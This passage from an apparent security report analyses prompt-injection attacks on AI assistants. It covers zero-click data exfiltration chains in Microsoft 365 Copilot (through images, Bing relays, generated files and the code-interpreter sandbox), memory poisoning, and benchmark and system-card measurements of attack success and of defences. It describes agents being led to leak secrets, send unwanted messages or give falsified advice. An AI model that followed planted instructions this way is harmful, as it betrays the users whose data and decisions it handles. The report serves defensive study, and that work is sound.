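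The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to flag it, as The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) explains. Varonis had used the same kind of entry against the consumer version of Copilot in an attack called Reprompt. Varonis reported it in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web. Taler writes that the team was surprised that the technique also worked in the business version.

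SearchLeak gave an attacker more choice over what to take than EchoLeak did, because the attacker's text was the request itself and could specify what to look for in the user's mail, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive. In Taler's example, Copilot finds an email and sends out its title, which contains a security code. Taler also lists salary information, earnings reports and acquisition plans as at risk. That list is based on what Copilot is allowed to read, and the example doesn't show anyone extracting those items.

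The data again left in a request for an image. This time the browser sent the request to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on Copilot's list of permitted addresses, and Bing then contacted the attacker's server. Getting a trusted server to make a request for an outsider is called server-side request forgery, and Taler notes that this type of flaw is more than ten years old. The new element was that the attacker could make an assistant put private data in the request.

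Microsoft and the US government's National Vulnerability Database disagreed about how serious the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, was. Both used CVSS, the standard scoring system. For a flaw that exposes confidential data, alters nothing and affects only the system that contains it, version 3.1 of the formula comes to about

score = 3.6 + 4.57 × U

rounded up to one decimal place. The 3.6 is for a serious loss of confidentiality. The 4.57 is for an attack that is easy, works over the internet and requires no account. U is 0.62 if a user has to do something and 0.85 if not. Microsoft counted the click and arrived at 6.5, or medium. The database assumed that no user action was needed and arrived at 7.5, or high, as Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports.

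Microsoft's lower figure fits the attack better, because SearchLeak required a click. But Microsoft also rated the flaw "critical" on its own, separate scale. The figure doesn't reflect how many employees would follow a link to a Microsoft address, or what is in their mailboxes.

Microsoft's record of the flaw, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), dates from 4 June, and Varonis published its account on 15 June. Microsoft again fixed the flaw on its own servers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's national computer security team, describes the attack as a research demonstration with no reports of active use.

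### ReLeak, December 2026

On 3 December 2026 Aim Labs, by then called Cato AI Labs, published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which presents three more zero-click chains in Copilot.

All three began as EchoLeak had, with an unopened email that Copilot could retrieve when the victim asked an ordinary question about work. Copilot didn't ask for further approval. The chains differed after that.

The data left through an image and then through Bing. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) compares this route with SearchLeak, which had needed at least one click. The identifier is CVE-2026-124115.

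**Files.** Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint. In this chain, the new document contained a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's servers contacted that address when they processed the stored file in the background. In Cato's tests, this happened one to eight minutes after the chat ended, even if nobody opened the document, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026). The vulnerability is CVE-2026-124132.

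Copilot's code interpreter runs short programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. They run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they can affect. According to Microsoft's documentation, such sandboxes have no network traffic in either direction, but Cato's researchers got code in the sandbox to send confidential data directly to an outside server (CVE-2026-78501).

The file chain differs most from the earlier attacks because a file can leak data after the user has closed the chat. An image leaks data while the answer is on the screen, when the user might notice something odd. A safeguard that examines only Copilot's answers could also miss the link, because it is in the document.

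The code chain worked despite an explicit promise in the documentation, which gave administrators who read it good reason to think that code execution added no way for data to get out. Rovo's administrators had a similar problem when they switched off web search but left another web tool running.

Only the code flaw had a public score when Cato published. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that the other two identifiers were still marked "reserved", meaning their full entries had not yet appeared. Microsoft rated the code flaw critical and raised its score from 7.4 to 8.6. Antipov gives no reason for the change. Under CVSS, a leak that reaches beyond the affected component scores 7.4 if it requires a user action and 8.6 if it doesn't. Microsoft may therefore have been deciding whether asking Copilot a question counts as a user action,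 which the CVSS rules, designed before assistants existed, don't clearly settle.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code flaw on 17 September, the file flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November, all on its own servers. Cato knew of no affected customers and no real attacks.

Other teams besides Cato found in the same period that code execution was a weak point in Copilot. In August 2026, Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, demonstrated that a malicious document could give an attacker continuing control of a victim's Copilot session. Knight (2026), in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*, reports that a single Word document was enough to get out of the sandbox and into Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes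 a flaw in a related Microsoft agent, Copilot Cowork, where the attacker's text came in through a skill. The flaw exposed Outlook mail, SharePoint files and chat history.

### The five chains compared

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak: images | ReLeak: files | ReLeak: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 11 June 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
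| Identifier | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2026-42824 | CVE-2026-124115 | CVE-2026-124132 | CVE-2026-78501 |
| What came in | Email | Link to Copilot's search page | Email | Email | Email |
| What was in reach | Anything in Copilot's context | Mail, calendar, SharePoint, OneDrive | Data the user could open | Data the user could open | Data the user could open |
| What carried data out | Image, through a Teams service | Image, through Bing | Image, through Bing | Created file, through background processing | Code interpreter |
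| Click needed | No | One | No | No | No |
| CVSS score | 9.3 | 6.5 (Microsoft), 7.5 (US database) | None public | None public | 8.6, first 7.4 |
| Reported | January 2025 | No public date | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 |
| Fixed | May 2025 | By mid-June 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 17 September 2026 |
| Known exploitation | None | None | None | None | None |

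Faisal describes showing images, writing files and running code as abilities that Copilot gained, each of which became a new way for data to get out. An attacker can, for example, have an assistant create a file, just as its user can. Files and code each added a new route, but images were already one in EchoLeak, so the image chain in ReLeak is an old route that had become available again.

In every chain, the last connection to the attacker's server came from Microsoft's computers, not the victim's. The Teams service, Bing and the system that processes stored files all acted as confused deputies, much as Copilot did. A company monitoring its own network would have seen, at most, an employee's browser connecting to Microsoft. ThaiCERT advises administrators to look for unusual requests to Bing's image service. That could help detect the image attacks, but not the file and code chains, in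 which the browser made no such request.

### Whether Microsoft has made progress

Faisal quotes Cato's judgement that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. Cato argues that Copilot still couldn't reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and that Microsoft's protections against injection blocked none of the three chains.

The image chain is good evidence for this. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by mid-June 2026, and within about two months Cato reported another leak through Bing. Taler says that SearchLeak needed three weaknesses: the link that started a request, a flaw in how the page displayed the answer, and Bing's ability to contact outside servers. Repairing any one would have stopped SearchLeak. If Microsoft repaired one of the first two, Bing would still have been usable in an attack that began with an email. That may explain the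 second leak, but Microsoft hasn't said which parts it changed.

Zenity Labs, the research group of another security company, made a similar complaint in 2025. It said that EchoLeak used a kind of attack on Copilot that researchers had disclosed almost a year earlier.

Microsoft fixed all five chains before the details became public, and customers didn't have to do anything. It closed the code route four to seven weeks after Cato reported it, depending on the exact date of the report. The file and image routes took roughly 12 to 16 weeks. EchoLeak had taken about four months, so Microsoft was no slower in 2026 and was much faster with the code route.

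Microsoft handles many unnamed flaws the same way. On 17 September 2026, the day it fixed the code route, it published records of 18 flaws in its cloud services, several of them in Copilot products. It had already dealt with all 18 on its own servers and knew of no attacks that used them, according to *Microsoft、Azure・Copilotなど18件の脆弱性を修正* (三村, 2026). TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft also fixed CoSnitch, another Varonis attack on Copilot, in the same way.

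Some Copilot flaws do require customers to act. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describes a March 2026 flaw in the Copilot and Edge phone apps and lists the affected versions. Users remained exposed until they installed the update.

Fixing flaws on the server also leaves customers dependent on one company. Microsoft took up to 16 weeks to fix the image and file routes, and during that time customers didn't know about them, so they couldn't decide whether to switch off a feature. Secrecy was probably the better choice, because publishing earlier would have told attackers too, but the delay makes server-side fixes look less reassuring.

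The lack of known exploitation is fairly weak evidence that no attacks occurred, because a victim of a zero-click attack has little to notice or report. Microsoft can search its own logs, and it said after EchoLeak that no customers had been affected. For ReLeak, Pixel Magazine and Antipov attribute the claim of no known exploitation to Cato, which would learn of an attack only if someone told it.

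Cato also has an interest in the verdict, because it sells products for protecting AI agents and testing AI systems. Ravia's earlier post on EchoLeak explained how Microsoft's protection had failed and ended by recommending Aim's. Varonis and Zenity sell security products too. These interests don't cast doubt on the flaws, since Microsoft repaired them, but they are a reason for caution about "too little progress", because Cato offers no measure of how much progress there was or how much would have been enough.

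It would be useful to know how much effort each attack took. Antipov reports that Cato used AI agents to find the ReLeak flaws. The researchers directed the agents, which wrote tests, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted what they tried next. The team may have needed this help because Copilot had become harder to attack, or automated searching may simply have become easier. There's no way to tell which without a count of failed attempts.

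More searching would also produce more disclosures even if Copilot were getting safer. Microsoft's monthly update for November 2026 fixed 1,235 vulnerabilities across its products (Nair, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes 1235 Security Vulnerabilities And 1 Zero-Day Vulnerability*). The named attacks are also a small and unrepresentative part of Copilot's record. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is an advisory for a separate flaw from May. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-54130* (2026) covers one from June that scored 9.8, higher than any of the five chains. The June flaw was caused by a missing identity check, an ordinary programming error that need not involve prompt injection.

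Cato is right about the underlying weakness. An outsider's email could direct Copilot in early 2025 and still could in the summer of 2026, although Microsoft had changed its protections in between. But Cato's evidence doesn't show that Copilot as a whole became less safe, nor does it show whether attacks became rarer or harder. Microsoft has been good at closing each route for data to get out after someone reports it, but this isn't enough because it keeps adding features that create new routes.

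### What Copilot's history says about other assistants

The same mechanisms apply to other products. Any developer who lets an assistant create files has to find out whether another program will open the links in them. If the assistant runs code, somebody has to test whether the code can reach the internet instead of relying on the documentation. These checks make sense even for a product that nobody has attacked.

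Five chains in one product are too few to estimate how often a product will have such flaws. Researchers choose Copilot partly because so many companies keep valuable data within its reach, and they publish the attacks that work. Microsoft also publishes identifiers for flaws it has already repaired on its own servers. A competing product with fewer published flaws may be safer, or it may have attracted less attention, or its maker may repair flaws without announcing them.

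Part of the problem is specific to Microsoft, which runs a search engine, a messaging service and a file store. Copilot's page trusted addresses belonging to all three, and any trusted service that can contact outside servers could relay data out. A small company whose assistant loads images from a single address has fewer possible relays.

Microsoft's size also makes repairs easier, because the company controls nearly every component in these chains. An assistant assembled from several suppliers' tools lacks that advantage, and customers can't assume that every supplier will respond as Microsoft did.

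A flaw in one Microsoft product doesn't prove that others have it. Companies can build their own agents with Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, and those agents can also use the code interpreter. Antipov reports that nobody has confirmed whether the ReLeak flaws affected these agents.

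## Changed answers, unwanted actions and stored instructions

The ReLeak attacks on Copilot needed a way to send data to an outside server. An attacker does not need one just to change what an assistant tells its user or does for them. For example, a supplier could plant a document that the assistant reads while preparing someone for a meeting. The assistant may then recommend that supplier on false grounds, send a draft the user wanted to check first, or save a false note that also affects later meetings.

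Tests of real products have produced both false answers and unwanted actions. In December 2024, The Guardian found that hidden text on a web page could change what ChatGPT's search tool told its users. Brodt and colleagues include this among the 36 cases they collected, along with an August 2025 attack in which calendar invitations led Google's assistant to operate smart-home devices and secretly stream video of the user. In August 2026, according to Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*, Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers and browser assistants. The attacks could take over accounts, and even users' devices, without the user clicking anything.

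### Altered decisions and actions in a controlled test

Such demonstrations don't show how often an attack works. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, measured this for OpenClaw and two related programs. OpenClaw is an agent that runs continuously on the user's own computer and can use its files, passwords and online services. The researchers wrote 406 attack tasks, 100 of them indirect prompt injections. In those 100, an honest user asks the agent to work with a particular document, and the attacker controls only what the document contains. There are 20 tasks of each kind:

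| What the attack changes | What the user asks for | What a deceived agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | A summary of a review or an audit | Reports the opposite decision and doesn't mention the change |
| Action | A draft reply, saved for later | Sends the reply |
| Target | Deletion of a temporary file | Deletes a different file, such as a program's source code |
| Condition | A return to the old version of a program only if the new one fails | Goes back to the old version although the new one works |
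| Scope | A reply on the team's behalf | Puts a password and an access key in the reply |

Only the last kind discloses private data. An automatic check counted an attack as successful if the agent's answer or files matched the attacker's goal. The researchers tested five models on each of the three programs. NemoClaw builds on OpenClaw's design by modestly separating parts of the system. SeClaw adds much more, including a filter for incoming content and a check that actions follow from the user's request.

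| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 65% | 63% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 62% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 49% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 17% | 23% |

On OpenClaw, attacks succeeded more than three times as often against the other four models as against Claude Opus 4.6. SeClaw cut the success rate by at least half for the two GPT models but didn't help the others. The success rate against Opus rose by six tasks in 100, which could be chance.

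The added protections also worked unevenly across the five kinds of task. SeClaw gave little protection on the kinds where the Gemini models were weakest, including reversed decisions and false conditions. Its filter was meant to help with decisions, actions and scope, where the injected text is easiest to recognise as an instruction, but the attack success rate in those three categories fell by only six percentage points on average across the five models.

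Niu and colleagues attribute Gemini 3.1 Pro's worse results to SeClaw's stricter format for tool requests. The format has required fields, which the model filled with passwords it had previously left out. This could account for some of the 13 additional successful attacks, but only 20 of the 100 tasks involve passwords. The format also doesn't explain why an agent would report a rejection as an acceptance.

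The percentages are useful for comparing these models and programs, but they don't measure a user's chance of being harmed. The user always pointed the agent to the attacker's document, so the test skipped the retrieval step that planted text normally has to pass. The three programs belong to one family, the Google services were simulations, and developers have since released stronger models.

### How a planted text becomes a memory

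Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile material in what an assistant remembers between conversations. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, studied it in an office agent that watches a user's inbox. The agent processes each new email or invitation and, depending on its design, saves a summary, a few extracted facts, a record of steps that worked, or the full text to memory. When the user later makes a request, the agent looks up matching notes and relies on them. In one example, the stored note gives a false address for a colleague, so the user's next message to that colleague goes to the attacker.

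*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark from November, describes the reading step as

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the user's request in session t, Mₜ₋₁ is the memory at the end of the previous session, ρ is the retrieval mechanism, and cₜ is what memory adds to the context. The attacker in this benchmark controls content that a tool returns in an earlier session, but no later request or tool result. A filter that checks only the new material in session t would therefore miss the attacker's text, which comes from the assistant's memory.

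Some memories are retrieved only when they are relevant, but Brodt and colleagues point out that memories saved by ChatGPT or Gemini can enter every later conversation, whatever the user asks about.

Torres and colleagues tested five research agents with four models. On average, the agents stored the attacker's material about 98% of the time and later acted on it about 60% of the time. The storage rate reflects the agents' design more than the attack, since agents of this type tend to keep every interaction. A product that saves only a few selected facts might store far less of an attacker's material. The 60% is more worrying because it means that stored material often changed how an agent responded to an innocent request.

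Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) also found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. Existing defences against prompt injection did not cover these attacks. Niu and colleagues also found limited protection in SeClaw, which can check its memory and restore an earlier version. In the 50 tasks that involved memory, these features lowered the average success rate by about one percentage point. Twenty of those tasks required no tampering with the memory, because the user asked the agent to save its findings from ordinary work and it saved passwords along with them.

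The origin of a memory is hard to trace because notes tend to leave out the details that would identify their source. A summary of an email may keep the claim but drop the sender and date, so the claim looks just like something the user told the assistant. Notes can also lose conditions. *MemSecBench* (2026) gives an example about registering a new supplier, where a temporary instruction becomes a permanent rule because the memory leaves out when the instruction was supposed to end.

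TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an attack outlined by the security company Forcepoint, in which a claim from a web page turns up weeks later in unrelated tasks. The delay makes the claim even harder to trace, because by then the page may have changed and the user may not remember visiting it.

### CoSnitch, August 2026

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. Two allowed an attacker to start a request when the user clicked a link, and to send out data from connected services such as Gmail. The third allowed an attacker to add text to Copilot's memory. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page the attacker had prepared, it returned a normal-looking summary but also saved the attacker's text.

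The saved text then affected every later conversation. In one of Varonis's examples, Copilot told the user that a security flaw posed no risk. No data had left the account, but a person relying on that answer might put off an urgent fix.

Varonis calls the change permanent, but the user could delete it in Copilot's memory settings. The difficulty was knowing it was there. The usual steps after an account is hacked, changing the password, ending all sessions and setting up the device again, would not have removed the attacker's text. According to Varonis, saving the memory also produced no log entry or other trace that security software would detect.

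Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft patched them on 18 August 2026 under the identifier CVE-2026-24301. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had used them in a real attack. TechRadar reports a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 for the whole chain, not for the memory flaw alone.

Rehberger had already used documents to change Copilot's memory. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how they led Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies, to add false memories or delete genuine ones. In one demonstration, a poisoned memory made Copilot send out secrets that the user typed in later conversations. Rehberger also changed the consumer version's memory with an uploaded file. Microsoft reported fixing these flaws in December 2025, the same month Varonis reported that a web page could also change Copilot's memory. Either the fix didn't cover web pages, or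 Varonis ran its tests before the fix took effect.

In the company version, memory was on by default. Copilot showed the user a small notice when it updated its memory, but according to Microsoft's documentation from April 2026, memory changes created no entries in the audit log, so an administrator looking into strange answers would have had no record of when a memory appeared. Rehberger recommends that an assistant save a memory on its own only if the user's message clearly shows that they want it to. Otherwise it should suggest the memory and let the user decide.

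### The comparison with malware

Brodt and colleagues argue that such attacks, which they call "promptware", have come to resemble malware. They adapt the kill chain, a security model that divides an intrusion into stages so that defenders can look for places to stop it. The counts below come from their 36 cases.

| Stage | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context | 36 |
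| Privilege escalation | The model does something that its training or instructions should prevent | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The model finds out, on the attacker's behalf, what it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text remains available for later use | 17 |
| Command and control | The assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or users | 11 |
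| Actions on objective | The attacker achieves the intended harm | 36 |

Researchers had demonstrated every stage in real products except reconnaissance, and the only case of that used a research application. The two cases of command and control involved ChatGPT in October 2024 and Microsoft Copilot in January 2026. The attacks that spread include some on ChatGPT, Google's assistant and the coding program Cursor. No attack went through more than five of the seven stages. Varonis has since written that an injected request could make Copilot list a user's connected apps, which would count as reconnaissance, but its tests focused on taking data.

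The model helps defenders find ways to limit an attack after an injection succeeds, such as keeping the injected text from reaching the assistant's memory, another agent or an outside server. Brodt and colleagues sorted existing defences by stage and found many for the first two stages, three each for command and control and for lateral movement, and none for reconnaissance. The comparison with malware also suggests that, after an attack, a company should inspect the assistant's memory as it would inspect an infected computer.

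The comparison overstates what attackers have done so far. Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks grew from two or three stages in 2023 to four or more in most later cases. The paper gives the number of attacks with at least four stages as 21 in one place and 15 in another, while its table lists 22. Part of the growth comes from a broad definition of persistence. In nine of the 17 cases counted as persistent, the attacker's text only stayed in an email, message or document where a search could find it again. If those nine were not counted as persistent, EchoLeak, GeminiJack and three others would drop from four stages to three.

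Privilege escalation is a similarly broad category. Brodt and colleagues define it as getting past a model's safety limits, but for EchoLeak and GeminiJack their table lists only that the system automatically retrieved the attacker's text and mixed it with other material. They have already counted this way of getting the text in as initial access.

The 36 cases are also a selection of prominent ones, mostly demonstrations by researchers, and only three are from 2023. They can show what is possible, but not how criminals' methods have developed. The list includes a real loss of $47,000 from an AI agent called Freysa, but this happened in a public game in which people paid for a chance to talk the agent into releasing its prize fund.

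Brodt and colleagues offer the stages as an aid to thinking and accept that attackers may skip or combine them. The attack on ChatGPT's search tool had only two stages, in which the injected text reached the model and then changed its answer. A company that ranked its risks by the number of stages would put false answers at the bottom, even if its managers used those answers to choose suppliers.

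### Why a wrong answer is hard to notice

Niu and colleagues detected data leaks automatically by planting made-up passwords with unique endings and searching the agent's messages, files and logs for them. A company can do the same with its own decoy passwords. A bad conclusion has no equivalent marker. The researchers could detect reversed decisions only because they had written the documents and knew the correct decision, but a user who asks an assistant for advice usually doesn't know the answer.

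An answer built from several sources can also be wrong even when nearly everything in it is right. Suppose two suppliers quote €10,000 and €10,400, and a planted document adds a false charge of €600 to the first offer. The assistant calculates €10,600 for the first supplier and recommends the second. A user who checks the two quotes will find them correct, because the error is in the added charge, which the answer may mention only briefly or not at all. An omission is even harder to catch, because an answer that leaves out a supplier's poor record contains no false sentence to check.

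An unwanted action by the assistant leaves a trace, such as a message in the sent folder, and a request for confirmation might have stopped it. When the assistant gives a wrong answer instead, the user carries out the harmful step themselves and reasonably thinks it was their own decision.

Source citations help with part of this problem. If the answer links the €600 charge to a document, the user can open it, see who wrote it and ask the supplier whether the charge is real. This works best for a single factual claim with a link beside it. A recommendation that weighs five documents is harder to check, since a list of links doesn't show which documents were decisive.

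A citation also can't show that its source is true. The link to a planted document may work and support the claim word for word. An assistant may also be influenced by sources it doesn't cite. In one of PromptArmor's attacks, Slack AI cited only the user's own channel, and Copilot could use the EchoLeak email without mentioning it. If the model selects which citations to display, an injection can affect that selection too.

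Developers could reduce this problem by having the retrieval software produce the list, since it has a record of every document it supplied. The list would be complete, but it could be long and would include documents that did not affect the answer. This approach would help less with memory, because a link to a saved note leads only to the assistant's own summary unless the software stored the page or email the note came from.

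To find out which source affected the answer, a developer could rerun the assistant, leaving out a different document each time. If the recommendation changes when a stranger's document is missing, someone should read that document. With five sources this takes five more runs, and it can fail if an attacker has planted two documents that support each other. Even when it works, a person has to judge whether the document is false or simply contains important news. Niu and colleagues did not test whether people would notice the reversed decisions, with or without citations.

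## How well training and filters hold, in tests and in use

Users who can't tell a doctored summary from a sound one depend on the product to stop the attack earlier. Developers try to make the product recognise attacks. They train the model to keep to the user's request when an email or web page contains an instruction, and they add a classifier, a separate program that labels text as harmless or suspicious.

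### Training against attacks

During training, the developer gives the model tasks in which some of the retrieved material contains planted instructions. The developer rewards the model for finishing the user's task and penalizes it for following the planted instructions. The model can learn only from attacks that people have already found, so the developer needs a constant supply of new ones.

OpenAI automated the search for the agent in Atlas, its web browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the method:

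1. An attacking model proposes a text to plant.
2. A simulator runs the Atlas agent on that text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model revises the text and tries again, several times, before it settles on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, makes the attacking model better at finding texts that work.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that beat the old one.

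The attacking model has an advantage over criminals because it has access to the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. It found attacks that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, some using strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on the reply, the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

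By 22 December 2025, every Atlas user had the retrained agent. OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the training, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Even a large drop in the attacking model's success would be limited evidence of protection against outside attackers, who may work quite differently. OpenAI considers prompt injection, like scams on the web, "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

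Rahman and Kim tested whether training of this kind carries over to a new situation. They used SecAlign, a published defence that trains a small Llama model to ignore instructions in a part of the context reserved for untrusted text. The ordinary model obeyed a standard injection in all 20 attempts, and the SecAlign model obeyed it in none. They then made the model a tool-using agent with a secret to protect. Reworded requests for the secret succeeded in 32.5% of attempts with SecAlign and 21.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

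SecAlign's developers trained it for text tasks, not for agents with tools, so this doesn't fairly measure how well it works on text tasks. It is still a warning for companies, which often connect a model to tools its developer never tried.

### Filters that screen what the model reads

A filter scores each email, page or tool result before the model acts on it. The developer chooses the score above which the filter blocks the text or raises an alarm. With a lower threshold, the filter catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

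Microsoft uses a classifier to look for indirect prompt injection, which it calls a "cross-prompt injection attack," in what Copilot reads. However, its protections stopped none of the three ReLeak attack chains. In what Anthropic calls auto mode, probes check tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction, and a second classifier checks the action the model is about to take.

Because attacks are rare, even a filter that seldom flags harmless messages can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 99% of injections but also flags 1% of ordinary mail. In a million emails, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and flag about 10,000 harmless messages, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be right. If the developer raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, more attacks get through.

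One advantage of a filter over the model it protects is that it only has to detect attacks. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to judge whether a page contained an instruction to pass on a secret. It flagged the attack pages in all 80 trials and raised no false alarms on clean pages. When the same model worked as an agent and had to summarise those pages, it passed on the secret in 62.5% of attempts.

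The researchers call the perfect score an upper bound because they had told the model which behaviour to look for. A filter in a real product also has to catch attacks that nobody has described to it. Llama Prompt Guard 2, for instance, flagged none of the false data that Choi and colleagues planted, which contained no instruction.

### How a test measures resistance

AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that Choi and colleagues used, shows how such tests work. Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2024 with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 test cases. A test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as sending a file to a stranger. The software plants the attacker's text in data the agent will read during the task. Afterwards it checks the state of the simulated mailbox, bank account or file store to see what the agent did.

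| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Usefulness without attack | Tasks the agent completes when nobody interferes |
| Usefulness under attack | Attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker |
| Attack success rate | Attacked cases in which the attacker reaches the goal |

The attack success rate means little without the other two measures, because an agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0% but be useless.

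In the first version of the paper, from June 2024, the models completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% once the researchers added a detector. These scores are now out of date. In Choi and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 followed only 0.2% of the benchmark's injections, but the false-data attacks that the benchmark lacked still succeeded about half the time.

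Most benchmarks also cover only a single session. Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026, 13 of them on benchmarks and evaluation, and found no benchmark for attacks that build up from one session to the next. MemoryDojo, released in November, has begun to cover such attacks.

### Figures from system cards

A system card is a report on a model's tests that the developer publishes when it releases the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. In the table, a scenario is one task paired with one attacker's goal.

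| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not reported |
| Coding, older attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, in 31 scenarios | 2.05%, in 18 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, in 38 scenarios | 12.80%, in 36 |
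| Operating a computer by its screen, 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios | 0.07%, in 2 |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios | 0% |

The browser test used all of auto mode as safeguards, while the coding and computer tests used only the probes. The figures are one release out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. That version's system card also has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

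The rows measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, built its benchmark from attacks that people submitted in public competitions, one of which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. It chose 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models, and nobody adjusted them to Fable 5.1. The 0.1% comes from five successes in 7,124 runs, so few that a repeat of the test could easily produce half or twice as many.

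For the coding and computer tests, Gray Swan used Shade, an attack program trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then attacked the new models without further training. Anthropic calls this setup deliberately generous to the attacker, since a criminal doesn't know the exact task in advance and risks detection with every attempt.

Neither Shade test covers the setting closest to an office assistant, where the agent calls tools for mail, files and calendars. The Gray Swan benchmark includes tool use, and attacks on Fable 5.1 there had a success rate of 0.0% after 15 attempts. That is reassuring about known attacks, but the card gives no matching figure for an attacker who trains against the task.

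#### What the older model contributed

The 9.26% reported for Fable 5.1 mostly measures an older model, Opus 4.8. Separate classifiers watch for requests about hacking or biology and pass them to Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests in the coding test with the older attacker. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.8 had scored 7.03% against Shade's coding attacks in its own system card.

Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself in that test and 2,826 in the test with the stronger attacker. None of the attacks on those requests succeeded, but this may overstate the model's resistance. The classifier had already removed everything that looked like hacking, which may have included the most effective attacks in a coding test. For users, the combined figure is the right one, because the product includes the older model.

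#### A stronger attacker on the same tasks

The two coding tests use the same 40 scenarios but different versions of Shade, so comparing them shows what a better attacker can do. Gray Swan trained the second version for longer and on more varied attacks. All four models in the table had their reasoning mode on.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
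|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked well protected in the first test, against the older attacker, but nine out of ten attempts succeeded against it in the second, where the attacker was stronger. It did better than both Fable models in the first test and worse than both in the second, so the first set of results would have been a poor basis for choosing a model to resist the stronger attacker.

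The probes stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but only about a fifth of those that would have succeeded against Sonnet 5. A plausible explanation is that Sonnet 5 already resists the crude attacks, and the remaining ones look least like attacks, so they tend to get past the probes too.

If the probes had let through the same fifth of attacks for Sonnet 5 as for Opus 5, Sonnet 5's attack success rate would have fallen to about 4%, but it fell only to 16%. Multiplying the failure rates of two defences gives the correct combined rate only if they fail independently, and two defences that both look for signs of an attack probably won't.

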